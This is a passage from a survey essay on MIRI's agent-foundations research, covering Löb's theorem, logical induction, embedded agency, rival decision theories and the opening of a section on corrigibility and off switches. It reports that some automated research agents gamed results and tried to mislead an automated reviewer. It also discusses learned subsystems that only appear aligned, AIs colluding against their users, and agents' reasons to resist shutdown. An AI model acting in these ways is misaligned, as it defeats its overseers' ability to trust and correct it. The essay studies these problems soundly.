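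Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial remedies. In the first, an agent uses a theory that can prove a slightly weaker one reliable, and gives the weaker one to its successor. An agent that starts seven levels up can therefore rewrite itself only seven times. The second uses an infinite sequence of theories and allows unlimited rewrites, but an agent can trust its successor only on statements of a restricted form, such as the claim that the AI does not destroy the world up to any given time.

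The relevance of this problem to real systems is debatable. Fallenstein and Soares conceded that no agent will reason about the physical world by formal proof, though they expected a self-improving system to use proofs when it wanted great confidence in its own code. They also noted that an early attempt to replace proofs with probabilities ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended the theorem to agents with limited computing power, so the problem is not confined to agents with unlimited resources. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, showed that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief also face the obstacle, and presented two sets of axioms that avoid it. But AI companies choose their next models by training and testing them, and no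 current system has to prove its successor safe before the successor can exist. People and machines do already face the broader question of how a weaker judge can justify trust in a stronger system.

### Putting a price on unproved mathematics

Work on the third problem, logical uncertainty, led to MIRI's best-known result on the agenda. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This fact then follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. Ordinary probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of this digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating any digits. Real reasoners, including any future AI, have limited time, so they need a sensible way to be uncertain about such facts.

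Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treated the problem as one of setting prices. Each day a reasoner quotes a price for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 30%. A slow process of deduction produces new theorems in the meantime. Traders may buy and sell shares at the quoted prices, using any strategy whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

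For example, if the reasoner prices both φ and "not φ" at 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and later pay out exactly $1, for a certain profit of 20 cents. A reasoner that kept making this kind of mistake would lose money without limit, so its prices must become consistent over time.

Suppose it prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for every large n. About a tenth of these sentences are true, as far as anyone can tell, so a trader who keeps selling the shares earns about 10 cents on each, on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits. A trader could then use that method, and prices would have to follow its predictions.

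Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. For any one trader, the algorithm can find prices at which that trader cannot profit by trading. It combines more and more traders into one large trader over time, and sets each day's prices so that this trader cannot exploit them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, states the main theorem that such an algorithm exists for any process of deduction.

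The stronger evidence for the approach is that many desirable properties follow from one rule. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that philosophers and logicians had wanted in a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. A logical inductor recognises patterns among mathematical truths long before it can prove them. It becomes well calibrated, learns what its own beliefs are, and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This self-trust partially answers the Löbian obstacle, because it uses probabilities to avoid the paradoxes that arise from proofs. But it covers only later stages of the same process, not a successor with a different design.

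One remaining property is that a reasoner should become certain of a general law as it sees more and more instances. No computable method can combine this with full consistency in the limit, so no later algorithm will satisfy the whole list.

Garrabrant and colleagues called their result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power because it assigns prices to every kind of sentence and cannot focus on the ones that matter for a decision. Most of its guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor. A logical inductor may assign absurd prices on any given day, as long as no trader can profit from such errors forever. This is a serious gap for the agenda, because Soares and Fallenstein wanted reasoning that people could rely on when a single mistake might be irreversible.

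### Embedded Agency and what came after

By 2018 MIRI's researchers had come to see most of the agenda's problems as consequences of one fact, that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019; first online in 2018) introduces this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside her environment. She is smaller than it and made of the same material, and she has to predict her own decisions as well as the rest of the world. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but nobody has a good theory of agents like Emmy.

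"Embedded Agency" divides the subject into four parts. Decision theory is much the same as in the 2014 agenda. "Embedded world-models" combines naturalised induction, ontology identification and logical uncertainty. "Robust delegation" covers agents that build smarter successors. It also includes corrigibility and value learning, because people who build an AI are in the same position as such an agent. The fourth part, "subsystem alignment", was not in the agenda. When a system searches a large space for something that performs well, it may find another system that pursues its own goal and has a reason to look aligned. This part is the closest to how people build AI today, because training a neural network is such a search.

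Löb's theorem also causes a problem for agents that choose actions by searching for proofs. Suppose that an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof that taking $5 gives more than taking $10, and takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time to search, it takes the $5. Let P be the statement that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields nothing. If the agent proved P, it would take the $5. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" would then be true in formal logic, because the agent does not take the $10 and a false assumption implies anything. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

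MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), one part of the online series, argues that embedded agents have to solve several problems that are different in kind from approximating AIXI, so even a good imitation of AIXI would not be enough. That seems right about the theory, because no amount of computing power puts Emmy outside her world. It's less clear that practice depends on the theory. Neural networks learn useful models of a world far larger than themselves, although no theory explains exactly why.

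Four years after the agenda, logical uncertainty had a partial solution, but Demski and Garrabrant still listed nearly all the other problems as open. *General agents need world models*, from 2025, proves that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Better performance requires a more accurate model, and one can extract the model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. This is useful for ontology identification, because a system trained only to succeed at tasks therefore contains a model to examine. But extracting a set of predictions does not show which of them are about diamonds, and the theorem leaves open the agenda's question of how to give such an agent a goal.

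### Can people delegate alignment research to AI?

Soares and Fallenstein gave two reasons for not leaving the agenda's problems to machines. First, an AI system that has something to gain by deceiving people may do dishonest work. Second, people cannot hand over a task they do not yet understand. Someone who knew nothing of probability theory, for example, could hardly ask a machine to find good ways of revising beliefs and then judge the answer. Soares and Fallenstein did write, however, that early smarter-than-human systems could take over part of the design work if people could sufficiently trust the systems' research.

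Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by asking AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, ran each one for about half an hour on a single chip and shared their results.

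Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. The agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once and could not copy a stronger model's behaviour. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

In all ten cases, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the automated audits, which use simulated conversations designed to provoke it. They did not eliminate the failures. In comparison runs on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

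Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, and starting from a human idea did not improve their results. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' methods were also fairly conventional. For sycophancy, 98% were variations on one published approach.

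In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the score may overstate how well the early version would do elsewhere.

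Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the reviewer, though, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 fails to recognise.

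This experiment shows that AI systems can usefully do alignment research. Soares and Fallenstein never denied this, and the experiment has little bearing on the narrower claim they did make. People had already defined each failure and built tests for it, so the agents did not have to decide what to measure, and no one had to rely on the agents' own account of the results. In the agenda's terms, this work is closer to computer vision than to designing a trustworthy agent.

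*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why the untested part may be more dangerous, even if the AIs doing the research are not plotting against anyone. Someone still has to judge whether good test results mean that a powerful new system is safe, and people are systematically bad at such judgements. Training an AI on human approval would teach it to make the mistakes that its reviewers overlook.

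Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a system's safety. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand, but if the errors would all come from one shared assumption, it is one in ten. AI systems that do research are likely to share assumptions if they share training data and a design. In most sciences, later failures expose such errors, but here a failure could be the release of a dangerous system.

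Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers make the same kinds of mistakes, so the relevant comparison is with fallible people working slowly. They give reasons to expect machine errors to be harder to spot, but don't measure how much harder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation of their findings, which is that they may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. For now, the evidence favours delegating the search for methods wherever good tests exist, while people remain responsible for the tests and the final judgement about safety.

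Part of MIRI's agenda would be easy to delegate to an AI. Bowkis and colleagues count proving a theorem among the tasks with a clear standard of success, since others can check a proof whoever wrote it. An AI could therefore safely look for a faster logical inductor. But Garrabrant and colleagues described a major obstacle before they could prove anything, which was that it wasn't clear what would count as a satisfactory solution. They chose to define a good reasoner as one that no efficient trader can exploit. An AI given that choice could propose a subtly wrong definition and follow it with hundreds of pages of correct proofs.

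## Decision theory for agents that can be predicted or copied

MIRI's agenda also included decision theory, which philosophers had studied for much longer than its other topics. The basic method is to work out what would happen if the agent took each available action, then choose the action with the best expected result. Soares and Fallenstein considered this unsolved because a deterministic program can take only one action in a given situation. If its code and inputs lead it to output b, then asking what would happen if it output c means asking about something impossible, like asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13.

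The program can't skip the question, though. Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that even a perfect decision rule has to compare b with c before it chooses b, so it needs some value for c. Usually this causes no trouble. A chess program can work out the position after a move it won't make. But suppose a copy of the program is running elsewhere, or someone has already predicted what it will do. When the program imagines choosing c, should it also imagine that the copy chooses c, or that the prediction was different? The two standard theories in philosophy answer this differently.

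### Two standard theories and four cases

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by how good the news would be if the agent learned it had taken that action. It uses the probability of each outcome given the action, so it counts what the action reveals about things it can't affect. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the action's effects and leaves the probabilities of everything else unchanged.

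The two give different answers in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor with a good record has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if not.

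Let p be the probability that the prediction is right. An EDT agent compares

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Taking only the closed box has the higher expected value once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. At 99% accuracy, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. A CDT agent reasons that the closed box is already either full or empty. If q is the probability that it is full, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is, and usually gets only $1,000 if the predictor is reliable.

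EDT's defenders point out that EDT agents end up richer. CDT's defenders answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and they offer the smoking lesion problem as a case in which EDT does worse. In this imaginary case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, while a CDT agent smokes. Abstaining doesn't remove the lesion, so the EDT agent gives up $1,000 for nothing.

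EDT has a well-known reply, the "tickle defence": someone who feels the craving already has the bad news, and smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept much of this and recommend that philosophers replace the case with one that the defence doesn't fix. In their preferred case, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. A perfectly reliable predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay on receiving it, or she has termites and won't pay. Given the letter, paying proves that she has no termites, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying has no effect on whether she has them. If the probability of termites is t, someone who always pays loses an average of (1 − t) × $1,000 more than someone who always refuses.

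EDT again does better than CDT in a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two players get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore gains $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does. Exact copies in separate rooms can't influence each other, but they will make the same choice. Two CDT agents defect because neither can affect what the other does, and they get $1,000 each. Two EDT agents cooperate because each takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and they get $1,000,000 each.

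Both theories do badly in a case adapted from Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift into the city if the traveller agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce this, but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying. A CDT agent therefore wouldn't pay, and neither would an EDT agent, who already knows that he is safe. Both can foresee this in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

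### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a remedy in 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong. The hitchhiker's difficulty is that arriving in the city rules out every possibility in which the driver left him behind, so he stops counting them. An agent that follows Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) continues to count them. It uses the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and with these it chooses a policy, which is a complete list of what to do after each possible observation:

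best policy = the π that maximises Σ P(outcome | the agent's program follows π) × U(outcome)

It then looks up its actual observation in the policy and acts accordingly. For the hitchhiker, if death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, the two policies are worth

- pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- don't pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The UDT agent pays, even though it is standing safely in the city when it does so.

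UDT combines two ideas. The first is that an agent chooses the output of a program, so its choice also determines what its copies do and what a good predictor expects. The second, which is harder to accept, is that the agent doesn't revise its probabilities before choosing. Suppose a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 on tails. It now tells you that the coin fell tails and asks for the $100. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so a UDT agent hands over the $100 even though it knows it won't receive the $10,000.

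An agent of this kind also has trouble being selfish. Before it observes anything, it doesn't know which of several copies it will be, so it has no obvious way to favour itself over the others. This may not matter for a machine that is supposed to care about the state of the world, but most people do care which copy they are.

### Programs that read each other's source code

The first idea in UDT, that a choice is the output of a program, led to a precise result about the prisoner's dilemma. Several economists and computer scientists had already studied a version in which the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit this program by defecting while it cooperates, but it also defects against a copy of itself that differs only in formatting.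 A program that instead runs the opponent's code to predict its choice gets into an endless loop if the opponent does the same.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a third approach, which six researchers worked on at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. The paper's program FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as the axioms prove only true statements about the programs.

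Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. The result isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and B mean "the second FairBot cooperates", with □ again standing for provability.

1. By the design of the programs, □A → B and □B → A.
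2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove this last implication also prove "A and B".
4. Proofs of A and of B therefore exist. Both programs find the proof they need, and both cooperate.

The theorem that stopped an agent from trusting its successor thus also lets two agents trust each other. The result depends on which action requires a proof. If each program instead defected only when it found a proof that the other would defect, the same four steps would show that both defect.

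FairBots can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, can even use different axioms. But they also cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would give them a higher payoff. Bárász and colleagues' second program, PrudentBot, therefore cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, exploits the unconditional cooperator, and cannot be exploited.

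For the second proof, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom stating that the original axioms are consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it can't prove that the defector will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that the axioms are consistent, which, by Gödel's theorem, can't be proved from the axioms themselves.

Bárász and colleagues argue that an agent deserves this sort of reciprocity only if its behaviour depends on predictions of yours. They use a joke about the common cold to explain why exploiting a trusting partner, which may seem unkind, can be reasonable. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it "cooperates" by staying mild, and nobody feels obliged to return the favour by infecting friends.

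No program is best against every opponent, because an opponent can always reward or punish some arbitrary feature of the program's code. The results also require perfectly reliable access to the code and possibly enormous computations. Bárász and colleagues say they do not yet imply that intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

Critch removed one unrealistic assumption by proving that FairBots with a limit on the length of proofs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians (Levine, 2026), lists how high the limit must be as an open problem. It also reports that researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer in the proof language Lean 4. Others have repaired the approach based on simulation by giving each program a small probability of acting without simulating, so that the programs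 eventually stop simulating each other. Levine warns that transparent AI systems could also use such methods to collude against the people they work for.

None of this amounts to a theory of rational choice, because FairBot doesn't take payoffs into account. Two FairBots would cooperate even in a game where mutual defection gave the best payoffs.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a general rule. They start with two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Both carry out the same calculation, so both results depend on the same mathematical fact. An accurate predictor is similarly related to an agent, because it works out the result of the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence".

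They state all three theories in the same notation. V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and E is the expected value. The operator do( ), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable by hand and then updates only what depends on it, according to a graph of dependencies. Each agent picks the action a that maximises one of these:

- EDT: E[ V | ACT = a, OBS = x ]
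- CDT: E[ V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x ]
- FDT: E[ V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ]

P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for its graph. A CDT agent changes its physical act and leaves earlier predictions fixed, while an FDT agent changes the output of its decision function and, with it, everything else that depends on the function. The observation x is also now an input to the function, so an FDT agent keeps the possibilities that x rules out and asks which output for x would be best overall. In this respect FDT closely resembles UDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies.

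In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent calculates the same expected values as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so it takes one. It smokes in the lesion case because a lesion doesn't calculate anybody's decision, so the probability of having the lesion is the same whatever the function returns. Against an exact copy, it expects $1,000,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting, so it cooperates. It pays the driver because the driver's judgement in the desert depended on what the function returns for "I am now in the city".

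The same reasoning applies to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An FDT agent that sees both boxes full leaves the $1,000. Most people find this odd, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, where most people think it is rational to pay.

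FDT agents also resist some kinds of blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once they receive the demand, so blackmailing them is profitable. An FDT agent refuses, so a perfect predictor never blackmails it. Refusing is still the better policy against an imperfect predictor if she wrongly targets a refuser less than once in a thousand times, because refusing then costs less than $1,000 on average.

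| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion, standard reading | smokes | abstains | smokes |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Hitchhiker, once in the city | doesn't pay | doesn't pay | pays |
| Letter about termites | refuses | pays | refuses |
| Blackmail by a predictor | pays | pays | refuses |

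Yudkowsky and Soares concede that for any decision theory, someone can design a problem that penalises its users, for instance by fining everyone who uses FDT. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the result depends on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem and not on how it decides. They had no formal definition of fairness. For example, they noticed that an FDT agent can never win a game in which players lose if they make the same move as a copy of an FDT agent, even though the result formally depends only on behaviour.

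### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought FDT to a leading philosophy journal. It presents new counterexamples to both standard theories and argues that FDT handles all of them. The title refers to an old story that philosophers have used against CDT since the 1970s. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting, because Death's appointment book already listed Aleppo.

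In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. The agent will die wherever it goes, so an FDT or EDT agent stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its own choice. If it expects to stay, it concludes that Death is probably in Damascus and that it should flee, but once it expects to flee, it concludes that it should stay.

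Some causal decision theorists stop this cycle by looking for a state of belief in which both options seem equally good. If s is the agent's probability of staying, and therefore also its probability that Death is in Damascus, the condition is

(1 − s) × $1,000,000 = s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which gives s = 0.5005. Both options then seem to be worth $499,500, although Death will find the agent in either city.

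Now someone offers the agent, for $1, a coin toss so random that even Death can't predict it. The agent knows that letting the coin decide would give it a 50% chance of survival. But by CDT's calculation the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, which is no improvement, so the agent keeps its dollar and dies. This case is more damaging to CDT than Newcomb's problem, because the predictor doesn't reward a strange disposition. The philosopher Arif Ahmed had raised a similar problem in 2014.

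Levinstein and Soares include a case in which the action they consider best is causally dominated, meaning that some other action would do better however things outside the agent's control turned out. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is also dominated, and causal decision theorists conclude that it is a mistake. Such a case therefore persuades only people who already think the dominated action is best. The coin case doesn't depend on that judgement in the same way. But it is only an argument against CDT, and a philosopher could accept it and still reject FDT, for example by adopting EDT.

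### Schwarz's review

The 2017 paper was harder to publish. Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, refereed it and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round. Schwarz (2018) then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Schwarz mainly objects to what FDT agents do once they know their situation. Someone who has already received the blackmailer's demand loses $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. They can no longer avoid being blackmailed, so Schwarz sees no reason why avoiding blackmail should count in favour of refusing. Similarly, anyone who faces two full transparent boxes gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one. In his view, FDT agents do well on average only because they face different situations from other agents. He thinks these cases show only that a reputation for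 irrational behaviour can be useful, which philosophers have long accepted.

He adds a case in which FDT seems to make its followers miserable. A man knows that having children would ruin his life, but he prefers a miserable life to never existing. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, the man would probably not exist. According to FDT, he should therefore have children, even though he already exists and nothing he does can change that. A man who follows CDT has no children and lives a better life.

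*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a reply on LessWrong, calls several of these criticisms unfair. The comparison in the last example is uneven, because the CDT follower benefits from having a father who followed FDT. If his father had followed CDT, he would probably never have been born. This answers the charge that FDT agents do worse overall, but not Schwarz's question of why a man who exists should act as if his existence were still in doubt.

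### MacAskill's critique and the Bomb case

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* opens by noting that many people in the online rationality community take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. MacAskill (2019), an Oxford philosopher, wanted to explain why, and his best-known example leaves out anything that might make FDT's advice seem sensible.

In one thought experiment, you must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box, and it will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated your choice and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that you would take the right one. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect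 your reputation or any later dealings.

An FDT agent takes the left box and burns, because it chooses by comparing policies. An agent whose policy is to take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left will almost certainly see one and pay $100. If its policy is instead to take the left box even if it contains a bomb, the probability of finding one is only 10⁻²⁴. This policy has the lower expected cost for anyone who values their life at less than $100 / 10⁻²⁴, or $10²⁶.

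MacAskill thinks that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a basic requirement that any decision theory should tell you to choose the best option when you know exactly what each one will give you. Here you know that the left box means death and the right box means losing $100, so he thinks a theory that recommends the left box is wrong.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies to MacAskill directly, and defenders have generally accepted that the agent should take the left box. Among a trillion trillion people who would do so, about one burns and all the others save $100. His description places the reader in the unlucky case. Defenders also question whether the agent has "no uncertainty". The predictor simulated you, and the simulated person may also have seen a bomb, so you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. If you are, taking the left box harms nobody and saves the real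 person $100.

The second reply changes the case more than it defends FDT. It works only if the agent has some reason to doubt whether it is the real agent or the simulation, such as the simulation being conscious, and only if the simulated agent cares about the real one. MacAskill could also specify a predictor that doesn't simulate anyone. The first reply does address the case as he describes it, but it depends on the assumption that a choice should be judged by how well the policy does across all the people who might have faced it, which MacAskill denies.

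He has two further objections that don't rely on intuitions about burning to death. One is that FDT makes a sharp distinction where there seems to be only a gradual difference. Under FDT, you should take one box if the predictor models your reasoning, but both if it relies on an equally reliable statistical pattern, such as how people from your home town tend to choose. Many real methods of prediction would lie between these. A defender of FDT can accept the two extremes, since the second case resembles the smoking lesion, but still has to explain how the theory handles the cases in between.

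The other objection concerns what it means for two physical systems to compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if foreigners read the sign as we do, but the same function if they take it to mark positive numbers, so the machines' physical workings don't determine whether the functions are the same. FDT's advice depends on which systems compute the agent's function, so it would also depend on such conventions, which it shouldn't.

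*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that if the predictor and the agent depend on the same function, taking one box must be the answer. This is true if an agent should act as though it controlled that function. But causal decision theorists can accept that the predictor and the agent are related in this way and still deny that the relation should guide anyone's choice. Nobody has yet given a general test for when the relation holds.

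### Counterfactuals about mathematics

FDT has to evaluate what would happen if its own decision function returned a different result. Since the function's result is a mathematical fact, this means reasoning about a world in which a mathematical falsehood is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning. Their formula avoids the difficulty by taking the graph G as given. Pearl has shown how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no corresponding method for subjunctive dependence.

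They argue that the difficulty is technical, because mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although it may well be true. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows yet whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent that has worked out its own choice knows it won't choose anything else. In classical logic everything follows from a falsehood, which is what led the agent in "Embedded Agency" to take $5 instead of $10. Levine suggests using a logical inductor to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate. But an agent can't learn what would follow from a statement it knows to be false by assigning a probability to one that may be true.

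Defenders also reply that CDT has the same problem, since in a deterministic world a CDT agent has to imagine doing something that it was never going to do. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, drawing on Schwarz, denies this in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. On this view, CDT doesn't hold the initial state of the universe fixed, so the agent never has to imagine a past that guarantees one act followed by a different act. The critics have the stronger argument. A broken calculator could show 3159 for 6288 + 1048, but there is no possible world in which the sum is 3159. Likewise, a CDT agent may be unwise to imagine that it alone will surprise a perfect predictor, but it can describe this scenario without contradiction.

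In the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog complains both that FDT is too underspecified to give any real recommendations and that its supposed recommendations are extremely implausible. These complaints can be true of different cases, but not both fully true of the same one. In the Bomb case the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, so everyone agrees on what FDT recommends. Both sides also agree that taking the left box has the better expected outcome as a policy chosen in advance, and that it is fatal for someone who can see the bomb. They disagree only about something no theorem will settle, which is whether rationality means choosing the best act in one's actual situation or following the procedure that does best across all the situations one might have met.

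Measuring how well agents perform won't settle the debate over FDT either. Topper had agents with different decision theories compete in a simulated evolutionary environment, and also reported that FDT performed well in standard game theory problems. Such a contest measures how well each type of agent does on average, which FDT's critics never claimed was the right test. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, an EA Forum essay, describes the debate as an impasse and reports that Schwarz has called this sort of recommendation from FDT "insane". It suggests that the two camps are doing different things, and that FDT makes more sense as a theory about commitments.

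Much of this dispute matters less to someone designing an agent, as MIRI hoped to do. Installing a decision procedure before a predictor examines it causally affects the prediction, so even a causal decision theorist would build a machine that takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent would choose to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind, though not in those where the prediction has already been made.

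But a designer does need the missing mathematics. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein asked what a program should do in a prisoner's dilemma against another program that makes the same choice 98% of the time. If the two agree because they share a calculation, changing the first program's choice would also change the other's in 98% of cases. With the payoffs used above, cooperating is then worth $980,000 and defecting $21,000. If the agreement is a coincidence, the other program's choice stays the same whatever the first does, and defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating. Nobody knows how to calculate which of these figures to use for two real programs that share only some of their code.

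## The shutdown problem, from toy model to present systems

Besides decision theory, MIRI's agenda covered how to build an agent that lets people correct it if its goal turns out to be wrong. Researchers at universities and AI companies studied a simplified version of this problem, a machine with an off switch, and by 2026 some of them were testing solutions on language models.

### Five conditions for an off switch

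In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, even though a goal-directed agent would normally have reasons to resist. A corrigible system lets people alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety devices or at least reports them, and builds only systems that are also corrigible.

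Nobody knew how to turn all this into mathematics, so the four researchers studied the crudest kind of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. They did not expect anyone to fit their button to a real machine, but they thought that the small case would reveal the general difficulty. They looked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
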